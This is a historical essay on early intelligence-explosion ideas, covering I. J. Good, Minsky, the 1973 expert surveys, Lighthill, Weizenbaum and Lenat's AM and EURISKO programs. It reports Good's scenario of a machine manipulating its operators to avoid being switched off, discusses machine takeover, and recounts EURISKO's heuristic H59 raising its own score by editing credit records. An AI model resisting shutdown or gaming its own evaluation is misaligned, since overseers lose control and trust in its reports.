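Most of the monograph is about the brain. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, or of human thought, or both. He started from the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that neurons which are active together become more strongly connected, much like the wheels in Alfred Marshall's imaginary machine. Over time, the neurons form groups that Hebb called cell assemblies. Good's "subassembly" theory modified this by emphasising smaller groups within the assemblies and assuming a central control. He usually assumed that the brain physically records a word as a cell assembly.

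Good was particularly interested in how people recall things. He estimated that a person can't learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer could already store that many. The difficulty was finding the right one. Good imagined a library in which each document has its own electrical circuit, tuned to the terms that describe it. A reader's search terms go to all the circuits at once. Each circuit responds more or less strongly, and a central control picks the document whose circuit responds most strongly. He thought human memory works in a similar way, with clues in place of search terms.

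Suppose a woman is trying to remember which of her 10,000 acquaintances told her a certain story. She remembers that it was a dentist. She knows 200 dentists, so the probability for each rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200. Good called the factor by which a clue multiplies a probability, here 50, the association factor. She also remembers that the person lives in Leeds, where 250 of her acquaintances live, which gives a factor of 40. If the two clues are independent, together they multiply the probability by 2,000 and leave about five candidates, but if all her dentists live in Leeds, the second clue adds nothing. Good therefore wanted clues to be independent as well as numerous, vivid and specific.

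Good had two reasons for thinking that the brain checks many memories at once. First, nerve signals travel too slowly for the brain to go through memories one at a time. Second, the statistics of language offered some indirect evidence. If the brain searched through words in order of how common they are, finding the 10,000th most common word would take 100 times as much effort as finding the 100th. But Benoit Mandelbrot's explanation of how often people use different words requires the effort to grow with the logarithm of a word's rank, so the 10,000th word would take only twice as much effort as the 100th.

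Good explained meaning as a way to save storage. People often remember what an explanation meant long after they have forgotten its wording. Similarly, when they hear a word, they replace the sound with the word it most probably represents and forget the details of the sound. Good called this regeneration, a term from telecommunications, where equipment restores a distorted pulse to its proper shape. Deciding too early loses information, so he thought it better to keep several possibilities open, each with a probability. Someone who hears a muffled word that could be "bear" or "pear" can wait to hear whether the next word is "tree".

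A machine would need some physical form of meaning too, if only to keep its cost down. But Good thought its designers might not need to know much about semantics. If they chose the network's parameters correctly and connected the network properly to the outside world, the machine would learn from experience and reinforcement, and teaching it would be like teaching a child. Turing had proposed something similar in 1950.

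None of this supports the claim that an explosion would follow. The subassembly theory concerns the first ultraintelligent machine, which people would have to design. Machines would design all the later ones, and Good asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

### Large parallel networks

Good expected computers to become about a million times faster than neurons. But the human cortex has about five billion neurons that can all work at once. If each neuron counts as one simple processor, a computer that does one thing at a time would still be 5,000 times too slow. He concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with a vast number of parts working at once. He wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain may use many of them to do the work of a few reliable components. He suggested linking the artificial neurons by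 tiny radios. Two neurons would be connected if they were tuned to the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning.

In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) went back to Good's monograph in November 2026 because he had only seen people cite it for a single paragraph. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was then estimating that an intelligence explosion would start in 2027, and Kaufman wanted to know what Good had expected. He reads the monograph's opening sentence as a fear that people would kill themselves off without an ultraintelligent machine.

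Good's forecasts that have held up best are outside the famous paragraph. The strongest AI systems today are very large neural networks running on chips that carry out thousands of calculations at once, and nobody had to program the meanings of words into them. In 1962 Good also predicted that people would be able to instruct computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible. Large language models have since made both possible. He also passed on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments with artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the networks were too small. The warning was perceptive, since all neural networks at the time were too small.

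Good's proposal to use radios was not taken up, and he seems to have been wrong about the order of events. Neural networks learned to write fluent prose and prove theorems before anyone had built a machine with the general abilities of a lizard or an ape. His foresight about neural networks is impressive for 1965, but it is no evidence that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because people designed these networks and he was predicting what would happen after people stopped designing the machines.

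### Campaigne's talk

Good's argument was circulating before the monograph came out. In September 1964, Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, gave a talk called *Time Is* to a military conference (Campaigne, 1964). The talk credits Good with the remark about the last invention. The bibliography lists a May 1963 paper by Good on the subassembly theory and the "economical construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

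Campaigne reached the idea of the last invention by a different argument from Good's. He was going through the abilities that Minsky thought an intelligent machine would need: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. Campaigne reasoned that if there is no limit on learning ("why should it be limited?"), then a machine that can learn is the last invention people will ever have to make. He didn't mention machines that design machines, or Good's condition about docility.

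Unlimited learning would not be enough for an explosion, because it could go on forever and still be very slow. Campaigne likened learning to evolution, which he thought might adapt to almost anything, but he called the analogy "painful" because evolution reacts so slowly. He also told his audience that he knew of no machine that had demonstrated induction, the ability to predict new events from past ones.

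Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine so that the human race would survive, but Campaigne thought that if people could build a thinking machine, they had to build it as a matter of self-respect, just as they had to climb Everest.

### Docile enough

Barrat complains that writers who quote Good's argument usually omit the final condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He takes this to mean that people won't know how to control the machine unless it tells them. The quotation on organism.earth stops just before the condition, but the novelist Vernor Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

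This condition is somewhat circular, because if the machine is docile enough to give honest advice on how to control it, people already have most of the control they need, and if it isn't, they have no good reason to trust the advice. The condition makes more sense if the machine is docile at first and people fear that it, or its successors, will not stay that way. They might then be able to check a safeguard the machine proposed, even if they could never have invented it themselves. Good did not go into this.

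Good had been more cheerful in 1962, when he wanted the world eventually to have only one such machine, an "oracle" under United Nations control. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed, the two machines would hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government. He was partly joking, but he never explained why two machines built by enemies would want to merge, or what the United Nations could do if the merged machine ignored it.

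By 1970 Good was taking the problem of control more seriously. In "Some Future Social Repercussions of Computers", quoted by lukeprog, he wrote that even if the chance of an ultraintelligent machine was small, the consequences would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He called for an association to study the matter and hoped that people would thoroughly discuss the implications and safeguards by 1980.

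Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good thought that the machine could get round this without using force. It could recommend its own operators, and advise their employers to pay them well and to choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace the operators with robots, then have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. He concluded that people should keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

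Wiener had worried that people might not realise in time that they needed to switch a machine off, whereas Good worried that they would realise it but no longer be able to. His story depends on people accepting the machine's advice about its own operators, a subject in which it has an obvious interest. A rule that someone else appoints the operators would block the machine's first move, but people used to taking its excellent advice on everything else may not want such a rule. The story also assumes that the machine wants to stay on, which Good didn't try to explain.

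In the same paper he considered what would happen if the machines took over and people died out. If the machines weren't conscious, lukeprog quotes him as saying, the result would be a "zombie world", complex but pointless. He gave this world a value of zero, and preferred it to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery, because he thought their value was negative. But in 1965 he estimated that a good future with ultraintelligent machines might be worth a million keynes, so by his own reckoning a world worth nothing would be an immense loss.

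In 1982 Good returned to the machines' aims. Philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, and he wondered whether people had to answer them before designing an ethical machine. He didn't rule out building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the answers. This has the same difficulty as asking the machine how to control it, because people would be relying on its good behaviour before they had worked out what good behaviour was.

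Good seems to have lost his optimism later. When the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he submitted a short biography of himself, written in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In it, Good quoted the opening sentence of the 1965 monograph and wrote that he "now suspects" that "survival" should be "extinction". He also wrote "He thinks we are lemmings" and that international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over, though in 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to make peace by themselves.

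## Minsky's threshold of self-improvement and the surveys of 1973

Good wrote about ultraintelligent machines as a statistician, outside the laboratories that were trying to build intelligent programs. Marvin Minsky, who helped found one of the leading laboratories, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came to hold a similar view. In "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence", the 1961 survey that explained why Friedberg's machine did worse than chance, Minsky wrote that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and might well dominate it. But he said he did not aim to guess about the future, and the paper ends with the more modest forecast that time-sharing systems, which let many people use one large computer at once, would soon make it affordable for a person to use a computer as a "thinking aid". Minsky thought such partnerships might lead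 the advance toward artificial intelligence for a time.

Minsky was bolder in discussion. In a study of past AI forecasts written for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes him as saying in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". At a panel discussion that year, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with more memory might still be able to match a person's intelligence in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. Friedberg had used a 704, and a 2015 smartphone was nearly three million times as fast. If a 704 had been enough, only a good program would have been missing, and a program that could improve itself would not have had to wait for better hardware.

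Minsky also bet that a 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. John Pierce, the head of research at Bell Laboratories, replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

### A program with a model of itself

The 1961 paper contains two ideas that Minsky later put together. One was "bootstrapping", in which a problem-solver works on its own methods, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had proposed for GPS. The other was about self-knowledge. Minsky reasoned that if a creature can answer a question about an experiment without carrying it out, some part inside it must behave like the thing being asked about, and he called this part a model. To tell whether it would fit through a door without trying, a robot needs a model of the door and a model of itself.

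A complete model of the robot would have to include the model itself, and so on endlessly. Minsky accepted that these nested models must lose detail and eventually vanish, but he rejected the economist Friedrich Hayek's conclusion that people can never fully understand their own minds. A computer can work from a written description of itself, and Turing had shown that, with enough memory, it can answer any question about that description that a larger machine could. This answers the objection in principle, but it doesn't limit how long the computer might take or show which questions would lead to an improvement.

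Minsky combined the two ideas in a September 1966 article for Scientific American. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the central passage. Minsky wrote that no program could improve itself much without "a rudimentary understanding of its own problem-solving process" and a way to tell which changes were improvements. A program with a model of its own workings could apply its problem-solving power to improving itself. He wrote that existing programs were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. But he predicted that once people write programs with a genuine capacity for self-improvement, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin".

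Minsky expected the machine to improve its model of itself as well as the rest of the program. It would have to, because every change to the program makes the old model slightly wrong. He also expected what people call consciousness and intuition to appear as the machine kept improving. That fits his 1961 suggestion that whatever a creature reports about its own mind comes from its model of itself.

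A better model can make the next improvement easier to find. Suppose one in 1,000 possible changes to a program is useful, and testing a change takes an hour. Without a model, the program may need 1,000 hours to find a useful change. A model that correctly rules out 90 per cent of the changes in advance cuts this to 100 hours. If the program then improves the model to rule out 99 per cent, the next search takes 10 hours.

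This would be recursive self-improvement, but the easy changes may run out. If only one in 10,000 of the remaining changes is useful, the better model still leaves 100 to test, and the program improves no faster than before. Minsky gave no reason to expect models to improve faster than useful changes become scarce. He simply asserted that the process would be "rapid", as Good had asserted his own claim with "unquestionably".

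Good's machine had to surpass every person at every intellectual activity before it designed a successor. Minsky's program needed to understand only itself and could be worse than people at almost everything else, so it might reach its threshold much sooner. His threshold is also easier to test, because an experimenter can give a program a copy of its own instructions and see whether it can improve them. Von Neumann had likewise thought that machines below a certain threshold could make only simpler machines, but he described the threshold as a number of parts, while Minsky named the abilities that programs below it lacked.

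Recognising an improvement may be the harder of these abilities. A program with poor judgement would use that judgement to assess changes to itself, including changes to the judgement itself. Samuel had avoided a small version of this problem by fixing one of the weights in his checkers program. A program that improved itself more generally would need a similar fixed standard, and it's not obvious what that would be.

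Minsky and Good also disagreed about what kind of program would reach that point. Good put his hopes in large networks of artificial neurons. Minsky predicted in 1961 that brain-like networks with little initial structure would "never threaten to compete" with deliberately designed programs at solving problems. He was wrong, and this matters for his scheme because the designers of a program like GPS could have given it an accurate description of how it worked, but nobody has such a description of a large neural network.

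In the same 1966 article, Minsky wrote that it was unreasonable to suppose machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. He left open whether people could keep control of them, "assuming that we would want to". The idea also reached people outside computing. Sense of Rebellion's *human enhancement beyond the machine age*, an essay on design, quotes the sentence about a rapid evolutionary process and says designers of toys, homes and cities should feel "some sense of urgency".

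### The Life article of 1970

Minsky said he never made his most famous forecast. It appeared in November 1970 in the American magazine Life, in an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. In that article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It would then educate itself "with fantastic speed", reach genius level in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months after that.

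Darrach wrote that when he checked this with other AI researchers, many thought Minsky's timetable a little optimistic and asked for 15 years, but none doubted that such a machine would come. People at Project MAC, the MIT research programme where Minsky worked, reportedly expected that once a computer could program computers, it would fairly soon lead to one that could design and build a far more intelligent computer, "and so on indefinitely". At Stanford, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg had wondered whether a computer could learn how people wrote its chemistry programs and then program itself.

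Darrach also quoted Minsky as fearing that "the spiral could get out of control". Minsky objected that a country could not safely unplug a machine on which its defence or economy depended, especially with the Russians only three years behind. The machine in Good's story of the same year keeps itself running by manipulating its operators, whereas the one in the version Darrach attributed to Minsky need not do anything to stay on, because people can't manage without it.

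Muehlhauser found good reasons to distrust Darrach's article, which would otherwise be the best evidence that many AI researchers expected an intelligence explosion. According to Pamela McCorduck's history of AI, Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach attributed to him. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the forecast was "made up". The article describes the robot rolling down a corridor and pushing a block off a platform, but Bertram Raphael, one of the leaders of the robot project, said the team was changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and never demonstrated anything for him. Raphael also said many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

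Some of the errors are obvious from the text. Darrach misspelled the robot Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that with the right equipment and instructions, Shakey could travel about the moon for months without help from Earth. Daniel Crevier, another historian of AI, wrote that it could barely negotiate straight corridors.

This makes the quotation doubtful but doesn't prove that Minsky never said it. In the 1997 interview, Minsky recalled sharing John McCarthy's "realism", the view that an intelligent system would take between four and 400 years. But the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981. The rebuttal would be better evidence of what Minsky thought in 1970, but in 2016 Muehlhauser was still asking whether anyone had a copy.

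The forecast's rapid rise after the machine starts to educate itself is close to what Minsky wrote in 1966, but its date is not close to anything he published. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which was optimistic but suggests decades. Darrach himself reported that Minsky and Seymour Papert had just begun a two-year effort to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes, which would have left little time to reach Shakespeare by 1973.

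The quotation was still being cited long after the denial. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses Darrach's article as its example of a prediction that AI is "just around the corner". It also reports that both experts and non-experts most often put AI 15 to 25 years away, which is similar to the 15 years that the colleagues asked Darrach for.

### What the surveys asked

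Claude Shannon, who had helped organise the Dartmouth project, was more sceptical than Minsky. In 1963 he considered what people should do if machines became smarter than them and started to take over, and wrote that "this bridge is a long way in the future". Individual quotations like these can't show how common either view was.

The first known survey of experts on the timing of human-level AI took place in 1972. Donald Michie, who led research on machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in the field or close to it, and published the results in 1973. He asked when there would be computing systems with intelligence at the adult human level. As Muehlhauser reports, 27 per cent of respondents expected them within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101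 because of rounding.)

The middle respondent therefore expected human-level machines between 1992 and 2022. Nearly three-quarters expected to wait more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with Darrach's impression that 15 years was a common guess. The two groups may have differed, since Michie included people who were only close to the field. Opinion may also have shifted in two years, because many researchers were discovering that methods which worked on small problems failed on larger ones. Michie doesn't seem to have asked respondents how confident they were, so an answer of 50 years could have been anything from a firm forecast to a rough guess.

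Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought it "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". So Minsky, Wiener and Good were not alone in this fear. But a takeover doesn't require an intelligence explosion, since machines might gain control gradually as people handed over more decisions.

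Oscar Firschein, Martin Fischler, Stephen Coles and Jay Tenenbaum reprinted Michie's timing results in their own 1973 forecast. They asked AI specialists about particular products, such as industrial robots and medical diagnosis systems, and how these would affect society. Such products are easier to make definite estimates about than "adult human level". But the answers are less useful for finding out whether the specialists expected an explosion, because someone can predict when a diagnosis program will go on sale without having a view on whether it could improve itself.

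The surveys are informative about attitudes to the threshold, and a good deal can be learned from them on that subject, but neither seems to have asked whether machines would improve themselves or whether one improvement would make the next easier. Michie's respondents gave dates for human-level machines but not for what might follow. A researcher who expected human-level machines in 2000 and superhuman ones a few months later would have given the same answer as one who expected progress to stop at the human level.

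### Lighthill and the combinatorial explosion

The best-known attack on AI in these years came from James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician who reviewed the field for the government's Science Research Council. In his 1973 report, he wrote that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He thought one general cause was that they had underestimated the "combinatorial explosion", the rapid growth in the number of possible combinations as a problem gets larger. He also thought that programs had done well mainly where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject.

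The combinatorial explosion works against an intelligence explosion. Suppose a program has ten choices at each step and can examine a million sequences of choices, which lets it look six steps ahead. Each time the computer becomes 1,000 times as fast, the program can look only three steps further, first nine steps ahead and then 12.

Better heuristics make far more difference. If the program learns to consider only the two most promising choices at each step, it can look about 20 steps ahead on the original computer by examining a million sequences. A self-improving program would therefore need to find better heuristics, not just run faster. But finding heuristics also requires a search, and the number of possible heuristics explodes too. On Lighthill's view, people would have to keep supplying the knowledge, one subject at a time, and the feedback would never start.

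Minsky already knew about the combinatorial explosion in search. In 1961 he had written that even a parallel computer made of all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long to follow every path through a game of chess, and that hardware alone could not solve every problem. He and Lighthill disagreed about whether machines could find ways around the explosion. Lighthill was right about the programs he reviewed, but wrong to treat it as such a general obstacle. AlphaZero learned for itself which chess moves were worth considering, and beat the best conventional programs while examining far fewer positions per second. But it didn't have to search for better ways of learning, so it doesn't show that such a search would be equally manageable.

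The report formed the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research in all but two universities, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. In the United States, a new chair of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, told members that such criticism was an excellent opportunity to step back, "though perhaps for the wrong reasons".

### Weizenbaum's objection

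Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that arguments about what computers could do missed a more important question. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's own statements into questions. It understood nothing, and Weizenbaum was dismayed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists saw it as a step toward automatic therapy. These psychiatrists included Kenneth Colby, whose "computer psychiatrist" also appears in Darrach's article.

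In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that computers ought not to do certain things, whether or not they can. He objected to giving them the work of a judge or a therapist, because he thought such work required an understanding that comes only from living a human life. He saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer might become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien to human concerns.

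Weizenbaum also distrusted the forecasts. In a 1983 review in The New York Review of Books, he cited Simon and Newell's claim that machines could already think, learn and create as an example of earlier boasts by computer enthusiasts. But his moral objection would stand even if every forecast came true.

For the same reason, Weizenbaum's argument does not refute the case for an intelligence explosion. A machine whose intelligence is alien to human concerns might still be very good at designing machines. People could decide not to build one, which would count as an outside limit, but they would need to agree, and his argument offers no way to deal with a rival who doesn't. His objection has more force against Good's hopes for using an ultraintelligent machine. In 1982 Good was willing to consider asking it to settle the basic questions of ethics, a job Weizenbaum would have refused it however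 intelligent it was.

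## AM and EURISKO, programs that searched for new heuristics

Lighthill thought that people would have to keep supplying programs with knowledge, one subject at a time. In the autumn of 1974 Douglas Lenat, a graduate student at Stanford University, had an idea for a program that could explore a subject with much less help. In *AM*, his doctoral thesis on the program of the same name, Lenat (1976) thanks a committee that included Newell and Edward Feigenbaum, who had called in 1963 for programs that learn heuristics. AM used heuristics to find new concepts in mathematics but didn't learn new heuristics, and its discoveries eventually dwindled. Lenat concluded that it needed new heuristics, and spent about the next six years on EURISKO, a program that could look for them.

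### How AM worked

AM started with 115 simple concepts, such as "set", "union" and "equality", and about 250 heuristics. It stored each concept as a frame, which is a form with labelled blanks. A frame had about 25 kinds of blank, including the concept's definition, examples, generalizations and worth. Lenat filled in only a few for each concept. AM only filled in the rest, so it had no theorem to prove and no defined end point.

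AM kept a list of possible tasks, called the agenda, with the reasons for each task and a priority calculated from those reasons. A typical task was to find examples of a concept. AM always took the task with the highest priority. If a second heuristic suggested the same task for a different reason, the task moved up the list. To carry out a task, AM gathered the heuristics attached to the concept and to every more general concept, and ran them until they finished or used up their time, on average about 30 seconds.

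A heuristic could fill in a blank, put a new task on the agenda, or create a new concept with a mostly empty frame of its own. One heuristic was to generalize any concept that turned out to have very few examples. Another, for any function whose results can be put in order, was to study the inputs that give the most extreme results.

### From sets to prime numbers

Lenat lists 256 tasks from what was perhaps AM's best run. In simplified form, the path to prime numbers was:

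1. AM looked for pairs of objects that were equal. It found very few, so a heuristic suggested generalizing equality.
2. Two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the rest of the lists are equal too. AM weakened this test by dropping the comparison of elements. The new test checked only whether both lists ran out at the same time, which made it a test for "same size".
3. AM then looked for a standard form that would be identical for any two objects of the same size. It replaced every element with the symbol T, so that (A B C) became (T T T). These rows of Ts are the natural numbers.
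4. AM applied its existing operations to the new objects. Joining (T T) and (T T T) gives (T T T T T), which is addition. Replacing each T in one row with a copy of another row gives multiplication.
5. A heuristic suggested looking at the inverse of an interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication splits a number into factors, and from this AM obtained the divisors of a number.
6. The heuristic about extreme results led AM to numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. Those with two divisors are the primes.

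AM went on to conjecture that every number above 1 can be written as a product of primes in only one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The first is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic and the second is Goldbach's conjecture. AM could check them on examples but had no way to prove anything.

Lenat considered it unfair to include a heuristic that could help in only one situation, and most of the heuristics on this path apply to any subject. But he also chose the starting concepts, including "canonize", the operation that produces a standard form in step 3. AM would probably not have reached numbers without it. Lenat wrote that AM received no help during this run, but his own list shows that it had to prompt the user for efficient ways to calculate square roots, factors and divisors.

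### Why the discoveries dried up

In about an hour of computing time, AM defined roughly 200 new concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 were valuable, another 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of time. A year later, his *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* more generously credited AM with rediscovering "hundreds of common concepts" in an hour. Even by the earlier estimate, AM's success rate was remarkable compared with that of Friedberg's machine.

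But the rate didn't last. Lenat counted two big steps up, from sets to arithmetic and from arithmetic to primes and divisibility, and AM's performance got worse as it moved further from its starting concepts. It defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties and dropped it. It spent time on the set of even primes, which has only one member. It also composed the operation "compose" with itself, then did the same with the result, which produced operations that nobody could use.

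Lenat's explanation was that heuristics are "compiled hindsight". People learn which approaches work in number theory by doing number theory, and AM had no heuristics drawn from that experience. It could apply its general rules to numbers, but it couldn't work out better rules.

AM started with 115 concepts and 25 kinds of blank, which gave it at most about 2,900 blanks to work on. By the end of a run it had 300 concepts and up to 7,500 blanks, but still the same heuristics for choosing between them. Runs usually ended because AM ran out of memory, but its performance had started to decline before that, so a larger computer would not have been enough.

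### Heuristics that change heuristics

In 1976 the remedy seemed simple. AM could explore any subject that Lenat described to it in frames, so he would make heuristics one of those subjects. Lenat admits in *EURISKO* (1983) that "time after time, the results were terrible". A heuristic has a condition and an action, and AM stored each as a single large piece of code, sometimes more than a page long. Changing a line at random nearly always ruined the code, as in Friedberg's experiments.

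Lenat gradually split the heuristics' conditions and actions into dozens of smaller parts, each with its own labelled slot. For example, many heuristics printed a message just before they finished, so he made a slot for final messages. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three. Since every slot had a known purpose, a small change to its contents now usually produced another meaningful heuristic. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, and could apply any heuristic to any other, or to itself.

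One such alteration began with a heuristic that Lenat calls H12, which EURISKO had used successfully many times. Another heuristic was to generalize anything that had succeeded that often. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant, followed by a slower test for whether it really was. H12's quick test had several conditions joined by "and". EURISKO copied H12 and changed the "and" to "or" in the copy.

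Suppose one condition is true of 30 per cent of concepts and another, independently, of 20 per cent. Joining them with "and" lets 6 per cent of concepts pass the quick test, while "or" lets 44 per cent pass. The new version passed its quick test much more often, but it was truly relevant no more often than H12, so checking all the extra candidates was wasted work.

EURISKO detected this and deleted the new version. It also wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited changing "and" to "or" in a heuristic's condition, another generalizing the quick test at all, and a third changing the main connective in any slot. EURISKO treated these as probably too extreme, so it followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. The first survived, along with a variant of the second.

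This meets the definition of recursive self-improvement used here, on a very small scale. EURISKO had learned something about how to change heuristics and could use it the next time it changed one. GPS never did this, and Soar learned new rules by a fixed procedure.

The results in mathematics were modest. In about 500 hours EURISKO evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful new kinds of slot. One heuristic recommended looking for a fast way to calculate an inverse function before using it for the first time. AM had lacked heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and EURISKO found no powerful ones.

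### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO did much better at designing fleets for a war game. In the Trillion Credit Squadron version of the science-fiction game Traveller, each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on warships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. The best design wins most battles, and tactics hardly matter. A ship has about 50 features, and with ten options for each there are 10⁵⁰ possible ships and even more possible fleets.

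Lenat typed in 146 concepts to describe the game and gave EURISKO a reasonable fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO changed the fleet at random, simulated battles lasting two to 30 minutes, and compared winners with losers. It turned the differences into design rules, such as a preference for more armour, and used them to guide later changes. It also found a more general heuristic that the best choice is usually almost, but not quite, extreme. For example, its final fleet had 96 ships when the limit was 100.

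At the national tournament in July 1981, most of the other players brought about 20 big ships with huge guns. EURISKO's fleet was slow and heavily armoured, with large numbers of small missiles. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire cut the enemy from 20 ships to 15 and EURISKO's fleet from 96 to 81. After four exchanges, the enemy had 1 ship left and EURISKO had 46. In the final, Lenat pointed out that he also had a tiny ship which almost nothing could hit. If he was losing, it could repeatedly hold the line while the others went for repairs. His opponent surrendered without fighting. EURISKO had found the ship by accident, when a lifeboat was the only survivor of an otherwise terrible fleet.

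The organisers changed the rules, and in 1982 Lenat won again with fast, unarmoured ships. The new rules made most of EURISKO's earlier designs illegal or useless, but the "nearly extreme" heuristic still worked and quickly produced a ship that decided the final. This is the best evidence that something EURISKO had learned made later learning easier. *eurisko lives*, a discussion among Traveller players, still calls Lenat "infamous" for these wins.

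Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40 per cent, and said that neither could have won alone. The program ran for 1,300 hours, mostly overnight, and each morning Lenat went through the results, deleting heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarding the ones he liked. All the unusual designs came from EURISKO, but he occasionally noticed mistakes in its design rules that would have wasted enormous amounts of time.

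Lenat also acknowledged that EURISKO had mainly found loopholes in the rules. A hit to a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. He thought the program's lack of common sense had helped, because the other players designed fleets that would have made sense in a real war.

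### Circuits, and a heuristic that took the credit

EURISKO's other notable success was designing three-dimensional computer chips, a field so new that it had almost no experts. Working from basic materials, it quickly reinvented familiar components such as the MOSFET transistor. James Gibbons, an engineer at Stanford, advised Lenat to work at the level of the paths current takes through the chip. EURISKO then used heuristics about symmetry to find a simple device that computed two logical functions at once. Only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times as long as EURISKO's search for fleets.

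EURISKO did badly when it worked on its own program. Lenat had described about half of its functions to it, and it tried replacing one standard test for equality with a faster, stricter one. Occasionally this helped, but most such replacements were "downright bugs". Lenat had also stored the instructions controlling EURISKO's overall search in a form it could edit. He hoped it would improve them, but every attempt introduced errors.

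EURISKO's ability to change almost anything also let a heuristic inflate its own worth. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO wrote, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, nearly the highest possible. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. Whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 had done nothing to improve EURISKO's discoveries. It raised its score by changing the records that EURISKO used to calculate the score. Any safeguard written in ordinary EURISKO code would have been open to the same kind of change, so Lenat moved a small part of the program out of its reach, much as Samuel had fixed one weight in his checkers program. (On another occasion EURISKO produced a heuristic saying that all heuristics written by machines were terrible and should go. Luckily, this was one of the first that it deleted.)

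### What had made AM work?

By 1983 Lenat had changed his mind about AM. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, the first version of a longer 1984 article, Lenat and Brown (1983) looked for the source of AM's success in Lisp, the language its definitions were written in. McCarthy had designed Lisp on a mathematical basis, and many mathematical ideas are very short when written in it.

In Lenat's example, AM's definition of a "set of sets" tested whether something was a set and whether each of its elements was a set. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. AM was making small changes to short pieces of Lisp. It seemed to be exploring mathematics because the changed code often happened to mean something.

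A definition's length matters because the number of possible definitions grows rapidly with each added symbol. If each position can hold any of 20 symbols, there are 3.2 million possible definitions with five symbols and about 10 trillion with ten. As AM built new concepts from old ones, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and fewer of its changes to them were useful.

Lenat had two explanations for AM's decline. One was that it lacked heuristics and would have to learn some. The other was that its concepts had become too long to express easily in its language, so it would need a new language that made them short again, and another after the next round of discoveries. Lenat came to think that the language mattered even more than the heuristics. Programmers had supplied AM's language and made most of the revisions to it for EURISKO, though EURISKO learned to add slots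 of its own.

Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna raised a more basic objection in 1984. They argued that the thesis described AM misleadingly and too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it, and that some important steps seemed to rely on special-purpose rules. *Some Documents on Am and Eurisko* attributes some of this criticism to misunderstandings caused by Lenat's informal pseudocode. But the thesis partly supports the critics. It presents AM's heuristics as separate rules, then says that in the program they are often interwoven in large pieces of code. As a result, Lenat couldn't easily measure what each one contributed.

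Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. The criticism is fair to other researchers but a little hard on Lenat, who had tried removing concepts and shuffling priorities, and had found that AM's general heuristics still worked when he added geometry. Haase (1987) observed in *Discovery Systems* that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines very close, but no generation of automated mathematicians followed.

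### Typing in the knowledge

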